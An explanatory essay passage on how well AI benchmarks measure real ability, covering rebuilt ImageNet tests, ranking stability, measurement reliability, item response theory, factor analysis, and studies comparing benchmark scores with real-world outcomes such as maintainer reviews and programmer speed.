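$$R_{S'} - R_S = \underbrace{(R_D - R_S)}_{\text{tuning to the old test}} + \underbrace{(R_{D'} - R_D)}_{\text{different pictures}} + \underbrace{(R_{S'} - R_{D'})}_{\text{chance}}$$

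Chance can't explain a drop of 11 to 14 points on a test of this size. Tuning was the explanation most people expected, since researchers had been adjusting their models to the same test pictures for almost a decade. If they had only been fitting those pictures, later models would have gained on the old test and stood still on the new one. Instead, a straight line described the results well:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2$$

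A model that scored ten points higher on the old test scored about 11 points higher on the new one. On CIFAR-10, which Recht and colleagues also rebuilt, the slope was 1.69, so a ten-point lead became about 17 points.

The remaining explanation is the pictures themselves, which seem to have been slightly harder in the new set. When the researchers selected only the easiest pictures from their pool, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly. The same classifier could therefore score 83% or 72% depending on small decisions about which pictures to keep, which makes any claim of "human-level" accuracy on ImageNet hard to interpret.

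Hardt defends benchmarks by distinguishing accuracy figures from model rankings. He grants nearly everything the critics say, including that researchers game benchmarks and that results often fail to transfer to the real world. Statisticians recommended locking test sets away, but machine learning researchers published them for everyone to use. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because they should have failed and didn't. He argues that people were wrong to focus on accuracy figures, which don't carry over even between similar datasets, because rankings often do. The order of popular models on CIFAR-10 largely matches their order on ImageNet, which matches their order on many other datasets.

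Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tested whether ImageNet's ranking of model designs holds on very different data. They used noisy material from the web to build a dataset as large as ImageNet but as different from it as they could manage. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, the designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. ImageNet scores were therefore a good guide to choosing a design for a dataset that its inventors had never seen.

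This result helps people choose a method, but not decide whether a trained system is good enough to use. Koyejo argues in *Compass and certificate* that policy researchers and machine learning researchers misunderstand each other because a benchmark can guide progress without certifying that a system is ready.

### Where the defence weakens for language models

Hardt thinks three conditions behind the stable rankings no longer hold. The first is that all the models learned from the same data. Language models learn from huge collections of web text, and outsiders can't tell how much of it resembled the test. A model may rank first because it trained on more text like the test. Hardt compares this to choosing between a good student who hasn't prepared for an exam and a worse one who has crammed.

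One remedy for unequal practice is to give every model the same training before testing it. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) examined 61 language models on 24 benchmarks. When the models were tested directly, their rankings were inconsistent from one benchmark to another. After each model received the same extra training for the task, the rankings agreed much more across benchmarks. A company that plans to adapt a model to its own documents should want this second ranking, because it shows which model will be best after adaptation. Someone who will use a chatbot as it comes has more reason to look at the direct score, which includes whatever the chatbot gained from earlier practice.

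The second condition is that each benchmark tested one task. Developers now combine many tests into one ranking, which creates the same problems as combining votes. A leaderboard that orders models by their average rank is using a Borda count, so adding a weak model can change which of two leading models comes first, just as response C determined the choice between A and B in the chatbot example. According to Hardt, the more varied the tests are, the more sensitive a combined ranking is to such irrelevant changes.

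Finally, when models outperform the people who grade them, developers use other models as judges, and these judges favour their own answers. Statisticians can correct for a judge's bias with a small number of reliable human labels. But if the model being tested is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction improves the estimate no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

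Quanta Magazine's October 2026 interview, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, sums up his view of current benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". This is consistent with his defence of ImageNet, whose record shows that benchmarks can produce trustworthy rankings under certain conditions. He doubts that today's leaderboards meet those conditions. Extending the defence to language models would require new evidence of the same kind, with rebuilt tests and equally prepared models.

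### Separating ability from error

Even a valid test measures with some error. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports an analysis in which Epoch AI ran the same models under different conditions. One model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, depending on the settings. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness moved a model's score by up to 15 percentage points. The company hosting the model mattered even more. GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on GPQA Diamond with some hosts and below 40% with others, partly because some hosts cut its answers short.

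Such errors can hide a real relation between a benchmark and an outcome. Suppose again that each score is a true value plus an error. The *reliability* of a measure $X$, written $\rho_X$, is the share of its variance that comes from true differences between models. The same fraction determined how much of the highest-scoring chatbot's lead was real.

If the errors in two measures are unrelated to each other and to the true values, they make the scores vary more without making them vary together. The observed correlation is then smaller than the true one:

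$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\rho_X \, \rho_Y}$$

Suppose a coding benchmark has a reliability of 0.9, managers' ratings of the same models have a reliability of 0.6, and the true correlation between them is 0.8. The observed correlation will be about $0.8 \times \sqrt{0.9 \times 0.6} \approx 0.59$. A researcher might conclude that the benchmark predicts performance at work only moderately well, when much of the drop from 0.8 to 0.59 comes from the unreliable ratings.

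One can rearrange the formula to estimate the true correlation, but the estimate depends heavily on the reliabilities assumed. If the researcher assumed a reliability of 0.4 for the ratings, the same observed correlation would imply a true correlation of 0.98. Errors that the two measures share inflate the observed correlation instead of lowering it. For example, if questions from two benchmarks have leaked into the same models' training data, the scores will correlate more strongly than the abilities they are meant to test.

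*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that researchers can't diagnose such problems from total scores. Its archive holds more than 10.7 million responses by 444 models to individual questions. With such data, researchers can use item response theory, a method that educational testers developed to estimate how each question behaves. In a common version, a model of ability $\theta$ answers a question correctly with probability

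$$P = c + \frac{1 - c}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $b$ is the question's difficulty, $c$ is the chance of a lucky guess, and $a$ measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If $a$ turns out negative, stronger models get the question wrong more often than weaker ones, which is a good reason to check the answer key. The formula assumes that a single ability drives the answers, so it can't itself show that a test measures only one thing.

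Researchers test that assumption with factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden qualities that could explain many scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, sets out the basic model as

$$x = Lf + e$$

where $x$ lists a model's scores on all the tests, $f$ lists its hidden abilities, $L$ shows how strongly each ability affects each test, and $e$ is error. This gives convergent and discriminant evidence a mathematical form. If two tests measure mathematics, the entries of $L$ that link them to the mathematical ability should both be clearly positive. The entry for a geography quiz should be smaller.

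This method tends to find one dominant ability in language models. Kearns describes a study by Ilić and Gignac in which a single factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in the scores of 591 models. In an earlier study of 29 models, the factor that explained the most variation had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count. The supposed ability may therefore be largely a proxy for model size.

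For example, suppose a model's mathematics score is its size plus some unrelated variation, its geography score is its size plus some other unrelated variation, and size and the two variations have equal variance. The two scores will have a correlation of 0.5 across models of all sizes, and a factor analysis will indicate a shared ability. Among models of the same size, the correlation will be zero.

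Computer scientists had tried a different approach, summarising existing scores with a few principal components and using these to predict results on new tests. These components also capture error, so they fit the existing tests too closely. Kearns combines the two approaches in a model where size influences hidden abilities, and the scores reflect both those abilities and error. On results from a public leaderboard, his model described the scores better than ordinary factor analysis and removed the dominant factor linked to size. It also predicted results on tests outside the original data more accurately than the computer scientists' method.

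Looking for a common factor across a group of tests has limits that better statistics won't remove. Companies tend to release models that did well in their own trials, so the models on a leaderboard aren't a representative sample. More importantly, researchers have to interpret the common factor themselves. If every mathematics test in the group uses exam questions, the factor may be skill at exams. To find out whether that skill is useful, researchers have to look at performance outside the tests.

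### Comparing scores with outcomes

Four studies made such comparisons. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* discusses the problem as the "benchmark-reality gap". The causes of the gap differ between studies and call for different remedies.

*Code that passes its tests.* In a study published in March 2026, METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project's code, to review 296 changes written by AI agents for three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers also reviewed the original human repairs, which the projects had accepted years before. They approved only 68% of these repairs, so their judgements were fairly noisy or had become stricter. After adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers' approval rate for the AI changes was about 24 percentage points lower than the rate at which those changes passed the automatic tests. The maintainers would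 have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed.

Most of this gap comes from the benchmark. Its unit tests check how the software behaves, but maintainers also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves other parts of the program intact. Some of the gap comes from METR's setup, which gave the agents a single attempt, whereas a human contributor normally receives comments and tries again. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the gap may be different for current ones.

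METR's trial of early 2025 involved 16 programmers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. They listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools for each one. The programmers expected the tools to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards believed the tools had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 39%.

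Coding benchmarks of the time showed rapid progress. Both results can be correct, because the gap comes mainly from the setting. A benchmark usually gives a model a self-contained problem and records whether the model solves it on its own. These programmers knew their projects intimately, had high standards, and spent time writing instructions, waiting and correcting the output. A newcomer to the same code might have gained from the same tool.

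METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published an update in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. Many programmers were also holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the study probably missed the tasks that AI would have sped up most. METR thought the real speed-up was likely to be larger and began to redesign the study. The original slowdown therefore describes early 2025, and the update is weak evidence about how much has changed since.

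*Medical advice for the public.* Bean also led a randomised study of 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Each read medical scenarios written by doctors and had to say what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult one of three chatbots (based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used their usual methods, such as a search engine.

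| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the chatbots | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. For naming conditions, nearly all of the gap arises when people use the chatbots, because the chatbots could name a relevant condition when given the full description. People often left out important details and didn't always pick the right suggestion from those the chatbot offered. The low figure for courses of action is partly due to the chatbots themselves. All three are now old, and a newer one that asked better questions might lose less accuracy in use. A benchmark of medical exam questions wouldn't show that improvement, because it supplies every relevant detail at the start.

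Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared programmers' coding activity with the software they released. They found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. A manager who measured the benefit of AI by lines of code would have got a very different answer from one who counted releases. Additional code still has to go through review, testing and decisions about what to build, so a company that speeds up only the writing will soon be waiting for those steps. Downloads could have lagged because the extra releases were less useful, or because users had no time for more software.

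### Who checks the outcome?

Each of these outcomes is itself a proxy for what researchers cared about. Maintainers' approval stood in for good code, but the maintainers rejected about a third of the repairs that their own projects had once accepted. Hours per task don't measure the quality of the work. The medical cases involved imaginary patients, and the right answer was the one that a group of doctors agreed on. Downloads don't show whether anyone found the software useful. A critic can therefore ask for evidence that an outcome is valid, then for evidence about that evidence, and so on.

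Goodhart's law also applies to an outcome once an organisation adopts it as a target. *Benchmarking Culture*, a summary of a conference talk, defines evaluation as measuring how far a system's performance differs from what people said they expected. It points out that once people express those expectations as metrics, "everything becomes optimization". If a newspaper judged its comment filter by how many readers stayed, for example, it might end up with a filter that keeps the comments that provoke the longest arguments.

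People can improve a set of imperfect measures by looking at where they agree, even without a perfect one to check them against. Physicists in the early nineteenth century had several kinds of thermometer, which disagreed at high temperatures, and they couldn't check any of them against the real temperature. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same kind agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made with different sorts of glass gave different readings, while air thermometers filled to different densities gave almost the same ones. This didn't prove that air thermometers were right, but it gave him a good reason to prefer them, and later scientists used them to develop better standards.

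The same idea works with scores. Suppose that researchers rate many coding agents by three measures: automatic tests, maintainers' reviews, and the number of faults that users report over the following year (reversed, so that a higher figure is better). If each measure reflects the same quality plus its own unrelated error, the three correlations between them are enough to work out the reliability of each. For the first,

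$$\rho_1 = \frac{r_{12} \, r_{13}}{r_{23}}$$

Calculating the reliability of the tests, reviews and user reports doesn't require treating any of them as the truth. If the tests and reviews correlate at 0.72, the tests and user reports at 0.63, and the reviews and user reports at 0.56, the reliabilities are 0.81 for the tests, 0.64 for the reviews and 0.49 for the user reports.

The calculation is valid only if the measures' errors are unrelated. Suppose that neither the tests nor the maintainers' reviews account for how slowly a program runs, and that this shared omission raises their correlation to 0.85. The formula now gives a reliability of 0.96 for the tests and 0.76 for the reviews, while the figure for user reports falls to 0.42. The user reports appear less reliable even though they are the only measure that could reveal the problem. To guard against this, researchers need measures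 that go wrong for different reasons, such as a test suite, a stopwatch and a survey of users. Three test suites written from the same bug report could agree perfectly and all leave out the same requirement.
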